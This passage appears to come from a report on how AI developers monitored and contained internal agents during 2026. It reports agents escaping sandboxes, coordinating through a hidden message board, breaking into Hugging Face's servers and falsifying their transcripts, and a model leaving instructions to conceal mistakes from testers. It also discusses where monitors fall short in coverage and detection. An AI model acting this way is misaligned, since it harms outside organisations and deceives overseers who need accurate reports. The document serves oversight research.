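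At the next stage, an AI reviewer reads the agent's recent messages, reasoning and tool use, looking for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. It runs at certain points while the agent is still working, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

If the reviewer notices, for example, that the agent used a colleague's password to rerun the test, an investigating agent examines the case. It can read the earlier history, reconstruct the order of events and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. OpenAI uses one kind of investigator for security incidents that may need someone to step in, and another for behaviour that researchers might want to study even without immediate danger. Because OpenAI treats internal Codex use as sensitive, a further stage compares the transcript with network logs and other evidence from outside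 the conversation. This check is valuable because the agent writes much of the transcript itself.

The next step is to tell a person. High-priority security alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, but only where OpenAI has turned paging on. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report on the October post, adds that false alarms have kept the company from turning it on everywhere. Only alerts from frontier training page people at any hour. Most others page people during working hours, and OpenAI has turned paging off for internal Codex traffic. In the example, the investigator might establish within minutes that the agent had misused a password, but it is unclear how soon a person would find out.

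#### Who can stop the work

Responders can examine the affected systems and contain the incident. Some critical alerts automatically pause the workload while responders investigate. OpenAI is also developing a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

OpenAI can stop a model in a research job through the Control Room system described earlier. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian-language report, explains that a monitor runs during the training of every frontier model and can order a stop itself. If Control Room breaks down or someone attacks it, the system blocks all requests to the models until it recovers. In early November this applied to frontier research, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. Any job in which a model acts as an agent also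 needs an approved safety justification.

Sometimes the person who gave the agent its task makes the decision. In July, IT Brief New Zealand reported on controls for long-running sessions in which a monitor could pause the model, and the user would then review the case and decide whether it should continue. This seems sensible when the agent has misunderstood an instruction, because the user knows what they meant. It is a weaker safeguard against sabotage, because the user wants the task finished and may have no security training, and a deceptive agent would have good reason to reassure them.

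### How OpenAI's system changed during 2026

The March system covered coding agents and reviewed their activity after the fact. By November, OpenAI had extended monitoring to much more of its internal work and was running many of the checks during sessions.

| | March 2026 | August 2026 | October to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity covered | Standard internal coding deployments | Reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all tool use by Astra | All internal deployments of frontier models that use tools |
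| Timing | Review within 30 minutes of a session's end | Target of an alert within 30 minutes of a concern | Checks during the work. Top alerts usually reach people within 15 minutes where paging is on |
| Response | Safety and security teams investigate | Teams must pause the activity if they can't clear an alert within 30 minutes | Responders intervene, and some critical alerts pause work automatically |

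By March, OpenAI had run the first version of its monitor for five months and reviewed tens of millions of coding sessions. About 1,000 conversations, or at most about one per 10,000 sessions, produced moderate-severity alerts, and many of these came from staff testing the monitor. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

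Alerts drew attention to a case in which an agent met an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it before settling on an approach that respected the restriction. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged these attempts, and it changed the instructions. Similar incidents became less common but did not disappear. An ordinary bug report might never have revealed this behavior, because the agent eventually completed the task in an acceptable way.

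A review that starts when a session ends can't stop anything the agent does during the session. If an agent works for six hours and causes damage in the first ten minutes, a monitor's report half an hour after the session ends comes more than six hours after the damage. OpenAI acknowledged that faster review would make the system more valuable for security, and hoped eventually to check actions before agents took them.

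The Hugging Face incident in July began during internal cybersecurity evaluations in which OpenAI had not turned on its monitors for misaligned behaviour, Diario TI reports. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists monitoring as one of four pillars of the company's response, along with containment, alignment and incident response.

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* dates the update that described the expanded system to 18 August. The most important part of the expanded system is a new duty to pause. If a likely violation of a critical security boundary comes up, the people responsible are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In March, by contrast, the teams received alerts so that they could investigate.

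The expansion requires substantial computing power. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds 20% to the inference compute being monitored, where inference means running a model to produce output. If a group of agents uses 1,000 hours of chip time, monitoring them takes roughly another 200, though the amount varies between workloads. The figure applies only to the activity being monitored, not to all of OpenAI's computing. Mowshowitz quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company had moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems.

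By late October, OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as Astra. It was also monitoring most workloads for models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. In November, OpenAI claimed to monitor all tool-using internal deployments of frontier models, which may leave out agents built on older or weaker models.

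### Two coverage figures with different denominators

In March, OpenAI reported that its monitoring covered more than 99.9% of traffic. In a pilot study that summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, estimated that only about 75% to 94% of traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA.

These figures don't directly contradict each other, because OpenAI counted internal coding traffic, whereas METR and Redwood counted all internal agent traffic from the stronger models only. The dates differ too. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July, four months after the March disclosure and while OpenAI was still expanding it.

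Both figures could be right. Suppose OpenAI's agents run a million sessions, of which 800,000 are coding and 200,000 are evaluations and other work. If OpenAI monitors 99.9% of the coding sessions and none of the rest, it covers 799,200 sessions, which is 99.9% of coding sessions but just under 80% of all sessions.

METR and Redwood's figure is therefore the better guide to how much unmonitored work an agent could do inside OpenAI, because it covers a wider range of activity, including the kind of work in which the Hugging Face incident began. For a million sessions of equal size, the percentages give the following numbers.

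| Coverage | Sessions covered | Sessions not covered |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 750,000 | 250,000 |
| 94% | 940,000 | 60,000 |
| 99.9% | 999,000 | 1,000 |

Monitoring 94% of sessions leaves 60 times as many unmonitored as monitoring 99.9%, and monitoring 75% leaves 250 times as many. Although the evaluators had access to internal code, documents and staff, their high and low estimates still differ by 190,000 sessions in every million.

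Being "eligible" for monitoring doesn't necessarily mean being monitored. METR and Redwood also found that the monitor may have failed to review about 10% of the Codex traffic it was supposed to examine between May and July, according to Diario TI. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, so this is directly relevant to the March claim. The claim may still have been true when OpenAI made it, but over those months the true coverage of coding traffic may have been closer to 90%.

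It is unclear whether the 75% to 94% estimate already allows for this failure. If it doesn't, and the same proportion of all eligible traffic went unreviewed, the monitor would have examined between 675,000 and 846,000 of every million sessions.

The pilot also revealed ways agents could, in principle, have escaped monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed most of these weaknesses and is still working on one. METR first relayed that all of them were fixed, then corrected its notice on 29 October. Neither group has verified the repairs or assessed the expanded system, so there is no independent coverage figure for the version now running. The old estimate probably understates its coverage.

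### Why coverage says nothing about the detection rate

Coverage is the share of activity that a monitor examines. The detection rate is the share of examined harmful sessions that the monitor flags, so a monitor could examine every session and still have a detection rate of zero.

Suppose that 1,000 of the million sessions involve serious misbehaviour, spread evenly. A monitor that covers 99.9% of sessions and detects half of the misbehaviour in them would catch about 500 cases. A monitor that covers only 75% of sessions but detects 90% of the misbehaviour in them would catch 675.

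Assuming that harm is spread evenly across sessions favors both monitors. Unmonitored sessions may be unusual, and an agent that wanted to avoid oversight would have a reason to act in them. The small unmonitored share could then contain a large part of the harm.

OpenAI has not published detection rates for its October system. In March, it said it couldn't yet confidently measure how much its monitor missed in open-ended real work. Misses are hard to measure because a company can't count incidents that nobody noticed. It has to plant known cases and see how many the monitor finds, and the planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones.

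The results OpenAI has released are encouraging but limited. By March, the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, along with others they had not reported. But employees report only what they notice, and they could miss competent sabotage because it would look like ordinary work. The monitor also got a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, though OpenAI acknowledged that the test was easier than real deployments in several respects.

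The absence of any top-severity case in tens of millions of sessions is hard to interpret for the same reason. If there had been three such cases and the monitor had an even chance of catching each one, it would have missed all three one time in eight. The lack of cases is evidence that scheming is rare, but its strength depends on the monitor's detection rate, which nobody knows.

A developer could raise the detection rate by making the monitor more sensitive, but this would also produce more false alarms. If ten out of a million sessions were harmful, a monitor that caught nine of them but wrongly flagged one in every thousand harmless sessions would raise about 1,009 alerts, of which only nine would be real. People woken at night by such alerts would soon stop taking them seriously, which helps explain both OpenAI's layers of automated investigation and its limits on paging.

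OpenAI compared monitors built on three GPT-5.6 models and found that those built on Sol caught significantly more than those built on Terra or Luna. It says part of the difference arose because it had written and refined the monitor's instructions for Sol.

Using the strongest model as the monitor has another problem. While OpenAI was training Sol, the model repeatedly added instructions for its future iterations on how to conceal mistakes or odd behaviour from testers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. That doesn't mean a monitor built on Sol would cover for another agent. But if a model were deceptively aligned, a monitor built on the same model might deliberately not report it, and the monitor's score on planted cases wouldn't necessarily reveal this. A weaker, more trusted model avoids some of that risk but might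 miss more, based on OpenAI's own comparison. Running both seems better than using only one, though it takes more computing power.

### What OpenAI's own tests show

OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying the recorded behaviour of the agents in the Hugging Face incident. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox. In the real incident, the agents breached Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours after that point. OpenAI believes the warning would have given responders time to step in before the models reached outside services.

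The test does show that the recorded behaviour contained signs that the current monitors can recognise early. If the monitors had raised no alert, OpenAI would have learned that its main repair had failed. Even a slow response might have been enough, because if nobody had looked at the alert for twelve hours, about 18 hours would still have been left.

But OpenAI already knew what had happened when it improved the system, and a monitor that recognises a past incident may still miss a new one that looks different. The agents in the recording also couldn't react to the monitors. If someone had interrupted them after the first alert, they might have stopped or tried something less obvious.

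The replay also measures only when an alert would have gone out, and OpenAI infers what the responders would have done with it. It assumes that the monitor is switched on, which was not the case in July. The replay is therefore better evidence for OpenAI's claim about its detectors than for any claim that the whole organisation would now prevent such an incident. Diario TI points out that no independent party has published a validation of the result.

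In July, OpenAI had similarly tested its controls for long-running sessions. IT Brief New Zealand reported that the company reran a few internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved and said the new controls caught far more of the misaligned actions.

#### The network escape of 20 September

An unstaged incident tested the monitoring system in September, when a research model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to get limited internet access from a supposedly isolated environment and contacted an outside chatbot. The system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Business Today reports that this let the team investigate while the training run was still under way. OpenAI then paused frontier reinforcement learning.

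This is better evidence than the replay because the monitor had no recording of the event to learn from, and a person answered the alert amid everything else happening that day. The whole sequence took about 18 minutes.

Still, monitoring only shortened the escape. The isolation that should have prevented it had failed, and the model had already reached the internet when the monitor detected it. Eighteen minutes was short enough to avoid lasting harm in this case, but a model that used the time to copy data out of the company could have caused such harm before anyone opened the alert.

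The quick human response also doesn't extend to other internal agents. OpenAI's October account allows alerts at any hour only for frontier training. Because 20 September was a Sunday, an alert that day from a workload with paging only in working hours might have waited until Monday under those rules.

One detected escape can't give a detection rate either, because OpenAI might not know about other escapes that its monitors missed that month. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. It adds that internal use reflects how OpenAI's researchers work, so the findings may not apply elsewhere.

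### The dependence on readable reasoning

OpenAI's reviewers rely heavily on the chain of thought. An agent's commands may each look harmless, while its written reasoning shows what they are for. In its 2025 post, OpenAI reported that reasoning models about to cheat often stated their intentions plainly, for example by writing "Let's hack". Another model could read this and flag it.

OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats just as often without mentioning it.

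Penalising a model when a monitor spots a bad plan in its reasoning is meant to stop misbehaviour, but it can make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. When OpenAI researchers penalised "bad thoughts" in 2025, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models learned to hide their intentions.

For this reason, when a training sample now triggers the misalignment monitor, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample in training. The monitor runs separately, so training doesn't have to wait for each investigation to finish. Keeping the sample and its reward protects the monitor, but if cheating earned the model a high reward, training may keep reinforcing it. The developer then has to correct the cheating another way, such as by fixing the task or improving the grading.

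OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken this policy by grading the chains of thought of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough training pressure on chains of thought would make them less reliable as evidence.

The problem appears to be growing even without such an accident. OpenAI said in October that advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, had gained greater control over what their chains of thought reveal. Monitors can therefore rely less on that reasoning, because innocent reasoning is weaker evidence of innocent intentions when a model can control what it writes. OpenAI's statement doesn't show that Astra uses this control to hide things from the company.

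Google DeepMind anticipated this in 2025, when its framework defined a level of ability at which monitoring a model's explicit reasoning would no longer be enough. OpenAI hasn't said that Astra has reached an equivalent point, and its staged system includes evidence an agent can't produce just by writing it. Network logs record a connection whether or not the agent mentions it. Activation probes look at the model's internal activity, although OpenAI is still evaluating whether they can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

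Agents can also interfere with the monitoring system. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reports that agents did this during two internal coding tasks at OpenAI, and that the company did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

OpenAI said in September that it doesn't believe the industry has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Engadget. A company has little commercial reason to say this about a safeguard it has just spent heavily on, so the alert times above are better read as progress on a problem that OpenAI considers unsolved.

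### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic also runs automated review of its internal agents, and its counts of the Mythos Preview incidents described earlier came from that review. It estimates that fewer than one in a million transcripts contained a clear cover-up. Anthropic must have searched a very large number of transcripts to reach that estimate, but readers can't tell from the rate what share of all internal sessions it examined.

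Unlike OpenAI's monitors, Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code can block a command before it runs, as it did with the early Mythos model. It can therefore prevent harm that a later review would only discover. But it has to decide quickly on limited evidence, and staff may stop using it if it blocks too much. The two methods work best together, with a quick check on each action and a slower review of the whole session.

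Anthropic's "eyes on everything" plan is broader than a monitor for coding agents because it also covers human insiders and the training process. The automated review is in operation and METR has tested part of the monitoring, but the full plan is still a goal.

It is much less clear what Google, Meta and xAI do. Google DeepMind has an exploratory proposal to monitor chains of thought, and Meta's and xAI's frameworks mention loss of control. None of this shows what share of internal sessions each company reviews, how soon a person sees a flag, or who can stop an agent.

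Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk of rogue deployments from agents used inside the companies. Taking part is a form of openness, but it isn't evidence that a company's monitoring works. METR doesn't list xAI among the participants. xAI may still monitor its internal agents closely, but without a figure for coverage, an alert time or a named person who responds, outsiders can't compare its system with OpenAI's or tell if it gets worse.

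## How internal agents are contained, and how containment failed in 2026

Monitoring helps only if someone can respond before an agent does serious damage, so developers also rely on containment, which limits the files, machines and networks an agent can reach whether or not anyone is watching. In 2026, containment failed during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, and agents broke into the systems of outside organisations.

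### Theft protection and containment

Security has two aims, which safety frameworks tend to treat as one subject. Theft protection keeps outsiders from stealing model weights, and containment limits what a model already running inside the company can do. Some measures, such as a cap on how much data can leave a server, hinder both a thief and an agent trying to copy itself out. But a company could protect its weights perfectly and still let an agent attack somebody else over an ordinary internet connection.

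Developers first concentrated on preventing the theft of model weights. In 2024, OpenAI outlined how it secures its research supercomputers, including measures to protect weights. METR's comparison of twelve frameworks lists weight security as a common element. Containment is much less prominent in the three frameworks compared earlier.

| | Theft protection | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Mandatory security controls for models rated High | One of several arguments OpenAI can use to satisfy its misalignment rule |
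| Google DeepMind, 2025 versions | Security levels against theft of weights, matched to capability levels | Could form part of a safety case for a model with advanced research abilities |
| Anthropic | Security standards against theft of weights (2025 versions) | Access restrictions are one suggestion in its industry-wide recommendation (version 3.4) |

OpenAI comes closest to requiring containment. Prioritizing protection against theft was reasonable in 2023, when skilled human hackers were a far greater threat to an AI company than its own models were. By mid-2026, it was no longer clear that hackers were the far greater threat.

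### The parts of a containment system

A developer testing whether an agent can find a security flaw in software runs the agent in a sandbox. This is often a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares its physical hardware with others. If the agent wrecks the sandbox, the developer can delete it and start another. Complete isolation is rarely practical, because an agent without tools can't do much of the work. Before July 2026, OpenAI's research sandboxes could include a command line, a browser and a way to install software, according to the company's technical report on the Hugging Face incident.

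Network limits determine which other computers the sandbox can contact. OpenAI didn't want agents downloading software packages directly from the public internet, so it ran an internal service that fetched packages for them. The service needed its own internet connection, so the sandbox's isolation depended on the service's security.

Permissions determine what an agent may do with the systems it can reach. An agent working for an employee often inherits that employee's access, which is usually more than the task needs. When OpenAI tested its controls for long-running sessions in July, one agent found that a resource had disappeared and began exploring other machines assigned to the same employee. It also tried to enter colleagues' machines, but the existing permissions blocked it. OpenAI rated the incident as low severity. Limiting the agent to the one machine it needed would have protected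 the employee's other machines too, but staff would have to stop and grant access more often.

The systems that hold model weights or run the monitors need separate networks and credentials. Otherwise an agent that takes over one research machine might be able to switch off the monitor that should report it.

Finally, the developer needs logs that an agent can't change. This means a system outside the sandbox writes them and stores them where the agent has no permission to edit. No log is completely tamper-proof, but an agent that can rewrite its own logs can mislead both the monitor and the people who later investigate.

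### The Hugging Face incident

The incident began in ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI uses tests like this to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. To measure the most a model can do, it ran this one without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity in its public products. Two models took part in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model did most of the damage.

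OpenAI assumed that the agents had no internet access and that each would work alone. Both assumptions turned out to be false. The agents reached the internet by combining previously unknown flaws in the internal service that supplied their software packages, and they used that service to leave messages for each other.

The dates below come from the technical report and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

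| 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file | OpenAI did not respond at this stage |
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents in ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package service | A security tool raised an alert. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
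| 4–7 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out the service | Responders found the compromise, rebuilt the service and restarted cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July |
| 13–19 July | Agents attacked OpenAI's own research systems and took control of a cluster | A security alert on 19 July started the main investigation |
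| 20–21 July | OpenAI shut down the remaining test runs | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and then told the public |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face pieced together more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, not yet knowing that its own agents were involved.

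#### The missed warnings

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The failure to act on the 27 June alert is the hardest to excuse. Responders traced the alert to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. They roughly understood what was happening two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but they let the test continue.

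The repair in early July was also too narrow. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and removed a shared credential, and the rebuild incidentally erased the message board. OpenAI then restarted the tests with the same research model and kind of tasks. Within about a day, the agents had found another way out and started a new board. The responders recognised a serious security compromise and closed it. But the leaders in charge didn't know the significance of the messages between agents, which another team had noticed in May, so the agents' behaviour went uncorrected.

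OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. The attack ended on 13 July without setting off an effective alert at OpenAI. The agents' activity against OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert on 19 July. If they had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have learned about the attack from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their records.

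#### How the agents behaved

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour over six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. About 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 later took part in the attack.

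Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had not been solved by any model it had tried before the incident, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An agent that can't solve its task may give up, report that the task is broken or look for a way to cheat, and the research model almost never gave up.

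OpenAI describes the search for solutions online as a main cause of the attack. Wijk and colleagues give a slightly different account, in which the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce the secret codes that would prove success. But after reading a public paper about the test, they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. They wanted to see other people's test runs on Hugging Face so they could fake a convincing solution.

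OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. The agents could have submitted the codes and passed, so the attack was useless even as a way of cheating.

It also didn't require hostility towards Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it had been exploring what it could do, with some caution. This is consistent with the milder kind of misalignment seen in the Mythos Preview incidents. It is somewhat reassuring about the model's aims, but it does little to help a company whose servers the agents have taken over.

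Many agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. Some refused to join, and a few tried to obstruct the others. But the refusals were fragile. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, treating that message as authorisation. A permission system should make that impossible, because another agent's approval wouldn't grant any access.

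The message board also made the agents more capable. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE, assigned hundreds of jobs to others and had some of them recruit agents willing to ruin their own test runs to gather information for the group. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even in a very long run. A developer that tests agents one at a time against capability thresholds may therefore underestimate what they can do once the barriers between them fail.

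#### Altered records

The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined contained false entries, which showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the examples they noticed were small tests, but they can't rule out having missed more sophisticated ones.

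The agents showed almost no interest in hiding their chains of thought. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on that reasoning, which would support the policy described earlier. But it would be unwise to rely on agents that falsify their actions to leave their reasoning alone. The result supports checking transcripts against network logs, as OpenAI now does for internal coding sessions.

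#### What the investigations concluded

OpenAI blames both the models and the environment. On alignment, it calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The scale was unusual, but "outlier" seems generous because similar behaviour had appeared in several training runs since May, and difficult or broken tasks are common in AI development.

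On security, OpenAI concludes that no single control is fully robust and that each protection needs others that work independently of it. For example, suppose an agent has a one-in-ten chance of getting past each of three barriers. If the barriers fail independently, its chance of getting past all three is one in a thousand. That chance rises towards one in ten if all three depend on the same package service, because one flaw in that service could open them all.

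The risk also grows with the number of agents. If 1,200 agents each made one independent attempt with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%. If agents can share what they learn, the others could then use the method that worked.

OpenAI deliberately ran the test without the instructions and software it uses around its public models, because a test with every safeguard running would not measure the model's full ability. After the incident, it found that these safeguards could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100. The reason for leaving them out was legitimate, but it means that a dangerous-capability test needs stronger containment and closer monitoring than ordinary work. In July, OpenAI made the mistake of monitoring most of its internal coding agents but not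 these evaluations.

The behavioural findings are better supported than the account of the security failure. OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the full extent of the compromise and the planned repairs. CrowdStrike, a security company, validated key findings, but OpenAI had engaged it as an adviser. Hugging Face's investigation independently supports the account of what happened on its servers. Readers depend mainly on OpenAI for what happened inside the company before and after the investigated period, although it has been quite forthcoming about its mistakes.

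### The incidents at Anthropic and Google

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic announced that Claude had also broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. A headline in Infosecurity Magazine said Claude had "escaped testing", which may be misleading because escaping means defeating a barrier, as OpenAI's agents did. In a misconfigured test, the barrier may be missing or in the wrong place, and a model that believes it is attacking a practice target may be attacking a real business. Better alignment might not prevent that, because the model could be following its instructions as it understands them. The developer has to check before the test that the targets are the intended ones.

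Anthropic disclosed another cybersecurity incident in September. In October it reported a larger set of milder cases, in which models used live websites in ways the company hadn't intended. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several. In one, Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation. In another, an unreleased research model submitted a real government form after it either failed to load the practice copy or closed it by accident.

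On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and did not intend to deceive anyone. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it did little damage.

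Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the ones it disclosed in July and September, and that seems right in terms of the harm they caused. The delay in finding the false police tip is more worrying. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and the department called the delay "unacceptable". OpenAI needed 11 days from the escape of 8 July to the alert that started its main investigation, though an attack by hundreds of agents is easier to notice than a small incident. Because Anthropic took so long to find the tip, it can't be very confident that it has found everything else.

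ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) mentions in passing that Google, like Anthropic, has had similar trouble. The mention doesn't establish whether Google's agents defeated a barrier or someone set up a test badly, so it can't support a comparison.

### Which failures broke a written commitment

OpenAI's July tests seem to have fallen outside the misalignment rule in its framework, so OpenAI may not have broken the framework. The rule, described earlier, covers large-scale internal deployment, and ExploitGym was a test. A critic could reply that tens of thousands of agents is large-scale by any standard, and that Hugging Face had no reason to care whether OpenAI called the work testing or deployment. But the framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level, and OpenAI first gave a model that rating in September.

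The requirement for strong security controls is harder to interpret. Agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and obtained credentials for the system that stores OpenAI's cloud secrets. If human intruders had done this, many people would say the controls weren't strong. But the requirement is mainly meant to keep outsiders away from the weights, and it sets no clear standard for resisting a model that OpenAI itself runs inside the network.

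Anthropic's misconfigured tests also didn't clearly violate its current policy or its "eyes on everything" plan. The policy makes firm promises mainly about reporting, and the plan is tied to a threshold that Anthropic did not announce meeting until November.

Some of OpenAI's failures weren't caused by gaps in a framework. Its staff had a working alert on 27 June and the authority to investigate it, but they looked at the evidence and made the wrong decision. Extending the framework to cover tests would help with the missing monitors, but it wouldn't necessarily have changed that decision. OpenAI also needed clearer rules about when to stop a run and who could insist on stopping it. It promised those rules in August.

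So none of these incidents is a clear example of a developer breaking a published promise about containment. This reflects badly on the promises, because the main rule on misalignment probably didn't apply even when agents from one AI company took over production servers at another.

### OpenAI's rebuilt research environment

OpenAI first responded on 20 July by blocking all outbound connections from its research sandboxes and cutting them off from the package service, which it later removed from that environment. It then restored access one workload at a time. By 18 August, as Help Net Security reported, the company had reduced standing privileges (permissions that stay active even when nobody needs them) and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. The strictest controls applied to Astra. A significant number of workloads were still waiting for upgrades.

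OpenAI based the new design on the assumption that an agent may take over any single part of the system. High-risk code must run in a virtual machine. One set of network controls surrounds the sandbox, and an independent set surrounds the wider cluster, so a mistake in one should not open a path to the internet. OpenAI has also tried to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries, and it is adding decoys that raise an alert if an agent touches them. These changes address the causes of the July incident, in which agents used one shared service both to get out and to communicate with each other.

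The largest change is that OpenAI will no longer let frontier models use the live internet during training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, October 2026). The company built an "offline world", a stored copy of part of the web where agents can practise searching, browsing and using applications. Agents can communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has approved.

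The offline world was not enough by itself, since a model had escaped from it on 20 September, as described earlier. OpenAI then assembled teams of agents using its best hacking models and told them to attack the environment. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The agents broke out of virtual machines and found a way to signal between separate machines through shared hardware. OpenAI strengthened its defences and restarted frontier training on 1 October. It has since made such attacks part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can go ahead.

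According to OpenAI's summary of the results, which ETV Bharat quotes, the attackers found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from OpenAI's monitors. They may still have found routes that were difficult to use or would have set off an alert. The containment therefore still depends partly on monitoring, and an agent that learned to evade the monitors would weaken the containment as well as the monitoring.

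#### What the offline environment doesn't cover

According to TechCentral.ie, OpenAI says fully isolating the environment isn't feasible yet because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections. Each connection is a possible route out, as the package service was. These connections are presumably much better protected, but OpenAI had tested and approved the sandbox that failed in July.

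A more important limit is that OpenAI uses the offline world only for training and evaluation. For internal deployment, it relies on alignment tests and monitoring, so an engineer's coding agent may still be able to reach the internet and the company's code. A coding agent has to see that code to be useful. But this leaves the strongest containment on unfinished models, while much of the sabotage described earlier would come from agents that staff trust with real work.

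Anthropic's remedy has the same limit. In October it ended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. That would not have prevented one of the cases it had just disclosed, which happened outside an evaluation. A researcher was using Mythos 5 for ordinary work when the model took data from a state agency's paid database without paying.

Training offline may also make safety research harder. A stored copy of the web will differ from the real one in ways that a capable model might notice, such as missing pages or forms that don't work. That would make models more likely to recognise when they are being tested, a problem already seen in Mythos Preview. Given what happened in July, training offline still seems worthwhile.

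#### What outsiders can confirm

There is public evidence for some of OpenAI's claims. The company contributed fixes to the Linux kernel and several other open-source projects, and programmers can read that code and judge whether the flaws were real. It also reported the weaknesses in the package service to JFrog, which makes the service. These records support the claim that OpenAI's attacking agents found serious problems. Outsiders can't tell from them how many problems remain, or whether the repaired environment works as OpenAI describes.

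Outsiders largely have to take OpenAI's word for the rest, including the removal of live internet access from all frontier training, the separation between sandbox and cluster controls, and the results of the attack exercise. There is even less public evidence for Anthropic's decision to take its evaluations offline. On the five-level scale, OpenAI's rebuilt environment is a safeguard in operation that the developer has tested. Charnock and colleagues want independent evaluators to test whether agents can bypass such restrictions, but METR's work at Anthropic in March concentrated on monitoring, and its work at OpenAI excluded the repairs.

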